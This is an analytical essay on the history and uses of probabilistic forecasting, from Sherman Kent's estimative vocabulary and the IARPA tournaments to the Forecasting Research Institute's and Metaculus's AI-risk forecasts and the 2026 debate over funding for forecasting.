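Kent reserved the word "possible" for important events to which nobody could honestly attach odds, and he allowed no adjectives with it. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because it suggested odds without stating them. His table of phrases and odds had no phrase for a 15% chance, which is a lot if the event is a war. Kent admitted that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" would sound more reassuring than the analyst intended.

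### Poets and mathematicians

Some analysts pasted the table on their office walls, and others laughed at it. The most serious resistance came from colleagues whom Kent called the "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. One told him that he was giving language a bogus precision. The poets liked phrases such as "may well" because they let a writer suggest a likelihood that the evidence did not let him state outright. They also argued that many readers were poets too, and would miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer expressed it. Kent admitted this but deplored it.

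*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion survey, found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about many other expressions. This supports Kent's complaint, but it also suggests that the poets were partly right, since a table cannot by itself change how people read. Kent gave up on an official vocabulary and instead kept pressing his colleagues about their wording. In 2015, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the agencies, finally tied a standard set of phrases to ranges of percentages.

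Kent thought writers often chose vague words, knowingly or not, to escape responsibility. The attack on Yugoslavia never came. If the board members had written down their numbers, the one at 20% would have had a Brier score of 0.04 and the one at 80% would have had 0.64. Instead, they all signed a sentence that would have looked reasonable whether or not the attack came.

Vague words also protect the officials who read them. An official who wants to arm Yugoslavia can take "serious possibility" to mean 80%, one who wants to save the money can take it to mean 20%, and both can cite the same estimate. If the policy fails, either can blame the analysts for being unclear. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan a "fair" chance of success. General David Gray, who had worked on their assessment, was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted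 on figures, because he believed others had misunderstood the word.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, said at a conference in June 2026 that high-status forecasters have little reason to give explicit numbers, because "the best they can do is tie" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). A widely respected expert gains little from a good score and can lose a lot from a bad one. Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of forecasters who care about their reputation similarly predicts vague forecasts.

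Clients did sometimes press Kent's office for numbers. Kent describes an official who asks how many long-range missiles China will have in mid-1970, and of what types. When the analysts reply that they cannot know, the official says he needs the figures for his planning and will otherwise get them from people who know less. The analysts usually gave in but attached warnings. Once, when they had to produce tables of weapons that did not exist yet, they printed a warning across the tables in red in case somebody separated them from the text. Planners can put a missile count straight into a plan, but it is harder to know what to do with a 30% chance.

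Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that intelligence agencies do not systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates, and that many officials and scholars defend this by calling such checks impossible or unwise. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report the same reluctance in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*. Many people in the agencies preferred to judge an analysis by having others review its reasoning.

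### The ACE tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tried to change this through its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, which held forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Five teams from universities and industry recruited thousands of volunteers and looked for the best way to combine their judgements. Each year the volunteers answered about 100 questions on subjects such as changes of leader, international negotiations, pandemics and economic shifts. One question, from September 2011, was "Who will be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012?" (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). Every question had a definite answer that would soon be known.

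According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, the teams sent their forecasts every day to an independent evaluator. The evaluator compared their Brier scores with those of a benchmark group, whose forecast was the plain average of its members' probabilities. IARPA's target was an improvement of more than 50% over the state of the art. This was a much harder test than any applied to the reactor study or the IIASA scenarios, because the client set the standard before seeing the results and an independent evaluator did the scoring.

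Each question's score was the average over all the days it stayed open, so a team scored better by being right early. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the research consultancy Arb points out that this averaging also weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign by tomorrow night, and a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that she will resign today and no chance that she will resign tomorrow. If she resigns today, the question closes and today's forecast determines the whole score. If she stays, today's forecast counts for only half, since tomorrow's is averaged in. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 33% today instead of 20%.

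The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led, beat the benchmark by about 70%. An improvement of that size would cut a benchmark Brier score of 0.20, for example, to 0.06. The case study reports that this gain was larger than the other four teams' gains combined. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, write that the project was between 35% and 72% more accurate than its rivals. Both work for Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, but the government's account also reports that the project won by a similarly wide margin.

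A one-hour online class on common biases and the use of base rates (how often similar events have happened before) made individuals about 10% more accurate, and working in teams also improved accuracy. Each year the project also put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average the following year, as it would have if they had merely been lucky.

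The project's algorithm then gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, so an average of 70% might become 90%. Pushing the forecast this way makes sense if people know different things. Suppose three forecasters would each say 50% without any evidence, and each has one independent clue that moves her to 70%. A person who knew all three clues would multiply the odds, (7/3)³, and get about 13 to 1, or 93%. If all three had instead read the same newspaper article, 70% would be the right answer. The project used questions that had already resolved to work out how far to push, which nobody can do for events such as human extinction.

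About 60% of the volunteers had graduate degrees, and many spent dozens of hours a week forecasting for a few hundred dollars a year in gift cards. They had few reasons to please anyone, since so little money was at stake and no employer was involved. Four of the five teams struggled to keep enough volunteers, and an agency or company that wanted to copy the method would need to find people equally keen.

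### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

The best-known claim about the project is that its forecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. The claim appeared in November 2013 in a column by David Ignatius of the *Washington Post*, who relied on an unnamed participant. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not know what Ignatius had seen.

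The published evidence comes from a comparison by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues. Since 2010 the agencies had run their own prediction market on a classified network. Traders used points to buy and sell contracts that paid a fixed amount if an event happened, so a contract trading at 60% of its payout implied a 60% chance of the event. On 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than this market.

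That method combined survey forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, so the result does not compare superforecasters with analysts. The two groups also used different tools. Arb describes how the project's other methods performed against the same classified market.

| Good Judgment Project method | Accuracy against the classified market |
|---|---|
| Surveys combined by the best algorithm | 34.7% better |
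| The project's own prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average of forecasters | Notably worse |

The algorithm therefore accounts for much of the gap, and nobody ran the analysts' judgements through it. Daily averaging also gave the survey forecasters, but not the traders in the classified market, an incentive to raise some probabilities. The analysts may also not have been working in their own fields. A reply to Arb's review gives the example of a specialist on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble.

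It is still remarkable that volunteers trading in a market without classified information did about as well as professionals trading in a similar market who had it. But a stronger claim was easier to sell. A 2017 article by the project's leaders said that superforecasters had beaten analysts by about 30%, which the comparison could not show. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler admitted that Good Judgment's website had used imprecise language and hoped they had fixed it. In March 2024 the company was still telling readers of its reports that the project's forecasts had "outperformed intelligence analysts with access to classified data".

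The vague wording that had troubled Kent also complicated another comparison. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested whether the classified market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Since the reports used phrases such as "it is likely that", five analysts who had not written them read each report and estimated the probability it was meant to convey. The market scored as more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the readers' own opinions had probably affected these estimates. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their personal forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they attributed to the reports, which suggests that a report's score depended mostly on who had read it.

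### Two citations a year

The classified market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. IARPA develops methods but does not run them, so it looked for an agency to take over the market. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the National Intelligence Estimates, took it over but later handed it back. Funding ended in 2020. One person close to the project estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports in its whole existence, or about two a year.

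To find out why clients did not use the numbers, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 officials and analysts who knew the market or ACE. The paper sorts their answers into five explanations, and an answer could fit more than one.

| Explanation | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts | 60% |
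| Decision-makers were not interested in probabilities | 56% |
| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
| People distrusted methods they could not follow | 8% |

One interviewee thought middle managers feared the prediction market because it would record where they had been wrong. Another called it disruptive because it gave junior and senior analysts' forecasts the same weight. A third had dismissed it as a pastime for bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job". Many interviewees thought the forecasts needed a powerful champion who would ask to see them.

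These percentages are less reliable than they look. Friedman and Horowitz interviewed people they already knew and those people's contacts. They asked how to make future forecasting programmes permanent, and inferred from the answers why earlier ones had failed. Both had published with the Good Judgment Project's leaders and thought the agencies should have made more use of the project. But their interviewees knew forecasting well, so they were unlikely to invent reasons for ignoring it.

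Some officials had a better reason than fear for ignoring the forecasts. One interviewee said that big foreign policy choices rarely depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. If evacuating an embassy costs $2 million and failing to evacuate before an attack would cost $20 million, evacuation is worth the money whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%. Forecasts of 20% and 40% therefore lead to the same decision. The difference between 5% and 12% would change it, although Kent's table puts both under "almost certainly not". The usefulness of precision depends on the client's threshold, and forecasters who don't know it can't tell which questions need a careful answer.

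Porter's account of why institutions turn to numbers also fits this case. Unlike the Army Corps of Engineers, intelligence analysts work in secret for a few officials, and few outsiders can demand to see their methods.

### Firms that stopped forecasting

Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary companies have also given up on forecasts. Adam Siegel has sold forecasting software since 2006, first through Inkling Markets and then through Cultivate Labs. In 2026 he reviewed his records of more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks, and wrote that no client had ever cancelled because the software was inadequate or the predictions were not accurate enough. They cancelled because too few employees took part or because nobody used the predictions, even the accurate ones. The two problems reinforce each other, since employees who see managers ignore their forecasts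 have little reason to make more.

Siegel had watched organisations disregard strikingly accurate forecasts of product demand, launch dates and budget overruns, and he blames culture and politics. Managers welcomed forecasts that supported their plans and ignored those that did not. Acting on the ignored forecasts would have required somebody to admit a mistake or give up some control.

Siegel has seen more of these projects than almost anyone, but he knows only the reasons clients gave him as their supplier. A client who thought the forecasts were poor might have found it more polite to mention low participation. His companies also sell their forecasts on accuracy, and he now sells forecasts as part of a broader analysis, which fits his diagnosis.

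Michael Story, who used to work for the Good Judgment Project, also writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that the few organisations that set up such systems have mostly abandoned them. Observers agree less about the cause. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), the forecasting group Samotsvety was much more confident that company markets fail to catch on than about why, but thought the likely reasons included a lack of good technology, the difficulty of writing informative questions and the social disruption that markets cause. Siegel's clients did not complain about the technology, and only 8% of the intelligence interviewees did. The interviews also support Siegel on lack of interest, but 48% of interviewees said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were, which suggests a simpler problem that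 better publicity might have reduced.

At Google, the problem was the choice of questions. The company twice ran a large internal prediction market. In Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, an organiser of the later one recalls realising "to my dismay" that it had not produced what executives needed. Employees had forecast whether Google would add a language model to Gmail by spring 2023, but executives would rather have known whether Microsoft would add one to Outlook. If that is typical, some managers had good reason to ignore accurate forecasts.

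Questions about competitors could help separate the two explanations. Unlike a forecast that the company's own launch will be late, a forecast that a rival will launch early threatens no manager's authority. If politics is the main obstacle, managers should use forecasts about rivals much more than forecasts about their own projects. The same organiser expects questions about events outside the company to avoid nearly all the political difficulties, and Samotsvety, which advises against company markets, makes an exception for such questions. Neither gives figures for how often managers used these forecasts.

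### A client writes to the forecasters

Good Judgment Inc sells forecasts directly, so clients can choose the questions. In late 2023 John Halstead commissioned the company to ask its superforecasters how the Covid-19 pandemic had begun. More than 50 took part, writing over 750 comments. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) describes how their combined estimate moved.

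| Date | Natural spread from an animal | Research-related accident |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2023 | 73% | 25% |
| Days after 21 December | 67% | Not stated |
| 23 February 2024 | 74% | 25% |

On 21 December the forecasters received feedback from the client, who asked about their assessments so far and wanted their reactions to several studies and articles. Their estimated probability of a natural origin fell by six points in the following days, then recovered as they studied recent genetic research and the history of viruses passing from animals to people.

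In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), Scott Alexander asked whether the dip was a problem. He imagined a client who favours the laboratory theory sending the forecasters a list of arguments for it. He wrote that the forecasters would benefit from seeing more arguments, but that a client could also bias the result this way. He thought that the probabilities had never quite returned to their earlier level, but the final figure was 74%, one point above the first, so the feedback had no visible lasting effect on the total. Alexander suggested that a late rise might reflect the outcome of a public debate on the subject, released on 18 February.

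Halstead's reading list had four papers for a natural origin, published in *Science*, *Cell* and *Nature Medicine*. The four items for an accident were an essay on Substack, a presentation, an unpublished paper and an article awaiting publication. Careful forecasters had probably seen more of the journal papers already, so even a balanced list could have moved them towards an accident. That would be an honest response to new arguments, and it would mean that a client can shift an estimate, at least for a while, without saying anything false or asking for a particular answer.

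The survey's closing date mattered more than the small net change in the estimate suggests. Good Judgment reported in its summary that a natural origin was three times more likely than an accident. If the survey had closed while the estimate stood at 67%, the reported ratio would have been about two to one. Halstead asked his questions less than three weeks into a survey that ran for almost three months, so their effect had time to fade. A client with an urgent deadline might have published the lower figure.

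Good Judgment could have measured the client's influence by sending his questions to half of the forecasters and keeping the other half separate until the end. Murrie and Boccaccini did something similar when they told forensic experts that they were working for different sides. Outsiders could ask about the client's influence only because Good Judgment published his name, the date of his feedback and his reading list. Many clients would want to keep those details private.

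The superforecasters behind the final average were also split. Of the 54 who gave a probability, ten thought an accident was the most likely cause of the pandemic, and ten weeks of discussion did not bring the two camps together. They mostly agreed about how often viruses jump from animals to people, but disagreed about whether Chinese officials had behaved like any authoritarian government in a crisis or like people hiding an accident. *Most experts believe COVID-19 was probably not a lab leak* summarises a separate survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which found a similar division among experts, with about a fifth thinking an accident more likely. The superforecasters and the experts were reading much the same research, so their agreement is weak evidence that either group was right.

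The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months, but the question of where the virus came from may never resolve. They said they would change their minds if somebody identified the virus's ancestor or the animal that carried it, or found records of Chinese researchers ordering DNA sequences that clearly matched it. Without such evidence, nobody can score the 74% forecast or tell whether 67% was closer to the truth.

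## Forecasting organisations and AI risk: the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

A client paid Good Judgment Inc for its forecast of how the Covid-19 pandemic began. Philanthropic funders pay for most published forecasts of AI catastrophe, so readers get them free. Many of these forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found after the Good Judgment Project, and from Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events.

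### Who pays for free forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs surveys and tournaments and publishes many of the results. It also advises governments and AI companies, mostly in private. Metaculus runs a public forecasting platform and, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, offers forecasting services to organisations, including tournaments on particular subjects. Good Ventures is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

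Open Philanthropy lists five grants to Metaculus. It also made seven awards to the Forecasting Research Institute, the largest in February 2025, according to its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Institute | General support, 2025 | $10,080,000 |
| Institute | Science of forecasting, 2022 | $6,305,675 |
| Institute | Panel of AI experts | $1,071,000 |
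| Institute | Four smaller awards | $385,000 |
| Metaculus | Platform development, 2022 to 2024 | $11,250,000 |
| Metaculus | Tournaments comparing AI models with people | $532,400 |
| Metaculus | AI forecasting tournament | $100,000 |

The institute's awards total $17,841,675 and Metaculus's total $11,882,400, about $29.7 million in all. This excludes a grant that Tetlock received in 2021 to plan the institute. The totals don't show what share of either organisation's income came from this funder.

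The institute's two big awards, each covering three years, were worth about $2.1 million and then $3.4 million a year. Similar funding gave RAND's early analysts more freedom over their answers than over their subjects, and Coefficient Giving has likewise funded questions it cares about. According to *Metaculus — Platform Development*, Good Ventures' record of the 2022 grant, the funder was also a customer, since it expected the platform to help it and its grantees plan for extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens.

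This money would have been hard to replace. In a comment on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a member of a smaller forecasting group recalled two funders interested in such work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving, and said both programmes had closed fairly quickly.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's best-known project is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast alone at first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations.

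Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. It asked forecasters to predict what other participants would say and rewarded them for getting close. If forecasters can't coordinate, the truth is a natural common target, so guessing each other's answers should push them towards it. But a forecaster can also do well by knowing which estimates are popular. The fifth of superforecasters who scored best on this measure put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. This is weak evidence for low estimates, because it is unclear whether reciprocal scoring identifies people who are accurate over decades.

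The experts' median estimate for extinction was 3%. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years at 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons.

Who took part probably explains some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material for the AI question also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and experts may have been reluctant to move far from that figure. In the institute's survey of the public, a change in the question's format cut the median answer enormously, which shows how much such cues can matter.

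Participants also complained about the quality of the debate. Several described careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, thought the discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, though it lasted nearly three months. The organisers had spread it over 59 questions, and he would have preferred to concentrate on the few that divided people about AI.

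The two groups disagreed much less about funding. The institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, and both gave AI the largest share. When it asked them to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons slightly ahead of AI. A foundation choosing where to spend its next grant could therefore have used the answers about the $10,000 without knowing whether 3% or 0.38% was closer to the truth.

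Coefficient Giving spends heavily on reducing AI risk, so it may not have welcomed the superforecasters' low figure. It still awarded the institute a $75,000 prize for writing up the tournament, and later the $10 million. This is evidence against the idea that the institute must produce alarming numbers to keep its funding. The evidence is limited, because experts in the tournament gave a much higher figure, and a funder could quote whichever it preferred.

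### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models scored well above participants' expectations on three benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Scott Alexander had earlier noticed a similar error in forecasts of the most expensive training run by 2024. The median superforecaster expected it to cost $35 million and the median expert $65 million, but he estimated that GPT-4 had already cost around $60 million.

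Sceptics' mistakes tend to be discovered first. A forecast that AI will not do something before 2040 can be proved wrong at any time before then, but a forecast that AI will do it before 2030 cannot be proved wrong until 2030. An early review can therefore make sceptics look worse than a later one would. This matters less for questions with a fixed date, where everyone's forecast resolves on the same day.

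The errors about AI progress are relevant to only part of the risk estimate. The chance that AI kills everyone depends on how likely very powerful AI is to arrive and on how likely it is to cause extinction if it does. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. The same group's median in the tournament had been 0.38%, so the wording or the occasion mattered. In the survey, the median rose to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, arrives by 2070.

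If the superforecasters concluded from their mistakes that such AI was certain to arrive by 2070, their estimate would rise to about 1%, still a third of the experts' 3%. Their record on benchmarks is a good reason to raise their figure several times over, but it is little help in judging the rest of the gap, which concerns what powerful AI would do. The correction would probably be larger if they came to expect such AI in the next few years, because they would be less confident that society could adapt.

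Other evidence suggests that short-term accuracy can't settle the larger dispute. In an annual survey, hundreds of people predict benchmark scores, company revenue and other indicators a year ahead. The survey's organiser noted that people who expected powerful AI before 2030 had performed about as well as those who expected it later. The organiser was commenting on the website LessWrong in a discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 attack on the field.

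### A standing panel of experts

The institute then set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it could question repeatedly. Open Philanthropy paid for the panel with a grant of $1,071,000 over two years (*Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. Arvind Narayanan is a co-author, although he has argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Most of the panel's questions concern nearer and more measurable outcomes than existential risk. For instance, the median expert expects AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030 and to assist in 18% of work hours.

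Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about catastrophe, which its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It also asked for forecasts under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks.

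| Median expert forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In its summary, the institute describes the increase from slow to rapid progress as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists explained that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

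The size of the harm affects the answer even more than the scenario. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. A summary of this survey could therefore fairly report that experts think a major AI disaster is more likely than not, or that they put AI catastrophe at 2%.

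The panel's first report contained a more basic error. The institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. Their average answer was 23%, which the report presented as the probability of that scenario. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, critics pointed out that the experts had not been asked for a probability. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will. The institute corrected the wording. The mistake was easy to make because readers want statements like "a 23% chance of rapid progress". Critics could catch it only because the institute had published its question.

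A question's exact wording also affects how forecasts are scored. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Many readers would say that the government had restricted an AI model, but the institute did not count the order because the question covered only initial public release and both models were already on the market.

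### Asking the models

Experts get tired and surveys take months to organise, so the institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. On 11 September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard it updates every week. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

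The Forecasting Research Institute forecasts catastrophic risks with the four AI models that score highest on a general index of AI ability, allowing one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. In the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the models' median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2030 figure is close to the experts' 0.3%, but the 2050 figure is three times as high as theirs.

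The institute's main argument for trusting the models is that in July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting skill. Such a test can only score questions that have resolved. It shows that the models are good at the kind of forecasting that made superforecasters famous, but, as with the superforecasters, it doesn't show how accurate they are on questions about 2050.

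The models' estimates are not fully independent either. The models were trained on text that includes human estimates of AI risk, and they can look up the panel's latest figures when forecasting. Two of the four come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, companies with a commercial interest in how dangerous people think AI is. Nothing indicates that either company has tuned its models' answers on this subject, but a client would ask about conflicts of interest if a human panel had the same ties.

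The software around a model also affects its forecasts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best bots in an autumn 2025 forecasting tournament beat the same models without that software by 5 to 11 points per question, about as much as nine months of improvement in the models themselves.

The models let the institute ask many more questions. It asked each model how its forecast would change if AI abilities grew faster than the model expected over the next six months. In that case, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

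### What a median hides

The median is the middle answer when the forecasts are ranked from lowest to highest. A few careless or extreme answers hardly affect it, which made it a sensible choice for the tournament, but it doesn't show how far people disagree. If five of nine experts put a risk at 0.1% and the other four put it at 20%, the median is 0.1%. If one of the five then changes her estimate to 20%, the median jumps to 20%.

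The mean of the original nine answers is 8.9%. A client who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use that figure, and would make a serious mistake by planning for 0.1%. But one participant who answers 100% to everything can raise the mean a lot.

AIRO's forecast for 2050 shows the problem on a small scale. The forecast is 6%, the median of four models' forecasts. The lowest was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must average 6%. Since neither can exceed 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. Three models therefore gave roughly similar forecasts, and Opus 5 gave a much lower one. The median would still have been 6% if Opus 5 had forecast one in a million.

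Changes in the median over time are also hard to interpret, because the institute replaces models as better ones appear. If a new model that gives 7.5% replaced Opus 5, the headline would rise from 6% to at least 6.75%, even if nothing had happened in the world and no model had changed its forecast. Someone watching the dashboard for signs of growing danger would need to compare the same models from week to week.

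### Numbers for companies and campaigners

Many clients want to know what would change a risk, which a single overall probability doesn't show. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides this information for biorisk. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, those annual rates amount to a 3% and a 14% chance.

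The participants then considered safeguards. In one package, AI developers keep their most capable models' weights private and protect those models against attempts to get round their restrictions, while companies that make synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The participants estimated that both measures together would bring the risk back close to its original level. The institute also summarised the study's key findings in a short memo.

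This form suits a company with a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk or capability that triggers some action. The company can run the virology test on a new model and look up what experts think the result means. The participants mostly expected AI to pass the test after 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that a leading model already had. Their estimate of the added danger was still usable because it did not depend on when a model passed.

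The 1.5% estimate itself can't be checked this way. No one has seen an amateur start a large epidemic with a chatbot's help, just as no one has seen a reactor's pressure vessel fail, and a 2028 without such an epidemic would be consistent with both 0.3% and 1.5%.

Joshua Rosenberg (2026), the institute's chief executive, writes in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated* that the institute's work informed decisions on the policies in which leading AI companies set out their safety thresholds. He mentions partnerships with some of these companies, but says he can't share many details. One reader replied that the companies' policies were poor anyway, and that superforecasters' low estimates might have made them worse. Rosenberg answered that the work mostly covered biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts had so far largely agreed. He may well be right that the work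 influenced the policies, but outsiders can't check, because the policies don't show which threshold came from which forecast.

Coefficient Giving has commissioned research from the institute to inform its grants. The tournament also helped inspire the funder's call for better AI benchmarks, because participants predicted that models would soon reach the top of most existing ones. Models improved even faster than participants had predicted.

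Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* asked for projects that would make AI forecasting more accurate or more relevant. Its example of an unhelpful result was a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%, which gives most people no clear reason to act. Coefficient Giving preferred forecasts of what would happen under a particular policy, such as the level of emissions after a carbon tax.

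Decision-makers need forecasts of what would happen under each of their options, but these are harder to check. If forecasters predict emissions both with and without a new tax, they can be scored only on the option the government chooses. The more closely a question follows a client's choice, the more likely that part of the answer will never resolve.

Metaculus has done similar work with the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that in 2023 published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development. Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes a two-day workshop at which its professional forecasters and outside experts used scenarios and probabilities to judge policies for reducing AI risk. The subject presupposed that the risk needed reducing, which suited the advocacy group. A group that thought regulation was the greater danger might have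 asked the same forecasters how much each policy would slow medical research. The forecasters could answer both questions honestly, and readers would draw different conclusions from each set of answers about what to do.

### The argument over funding

On 25 February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It had planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI forecasting tools and was still reviewing proposals, but now expected to support fewer of them. The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one named Navigating Transformative AI.

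After the closure, a trader who had held first place for about a year on Manifold, a prediction market, wrote *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimated that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into forecasting and asked what the money had achieved. Donors to animal welfare can point to hens freed from cages, and donors to malaria charities can point to lives saved, but he could find no comparable case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. He thought the field had started with a tool and then looked for problems to use it on, and that it survived because forecasting was fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

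A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* had made a similar complaint earlier, when Open Philanthropy announced its forecasting programme, calling the public impact per dollar of Metaculus and another platform underwhelming.

The trader made at least one factual error. He wrote that the Swift Centre, a British forecasting group, had received millions of dollars in funding. Someone from the centre replied that it earned most of its money from organisations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions, including leading AI companies, and the trader agreed to correct the figure. The same person shared some of his doubts and thought funders had put too much money into platforms and research and too little into helping institutions use forecasts. Adam Siegel, whose own clients had ignored accurate forecasts, also agreed that forecasts had seldom changed decisions, but he blamed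 the organisations.

Rosenberg replied at length and declared his interest as chief executive. He noted that the International AI Safety Report and several other reports for policymakers cite the institute's research. He also argued that forecasts about AI, including those of other groups, already influence many people's careers, and that better ones would help direct talent and money. He thought critics should compare the institute with think tanks and research groups that publish data, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. He argued that prediction markets can't replace the institute because they give traders little reward for forecasting distant or unlikely events and seldom attract experts whom a government report can easily cite.

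In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the resolved questions, but a government may still prefer the experts because it can defend relying on them.

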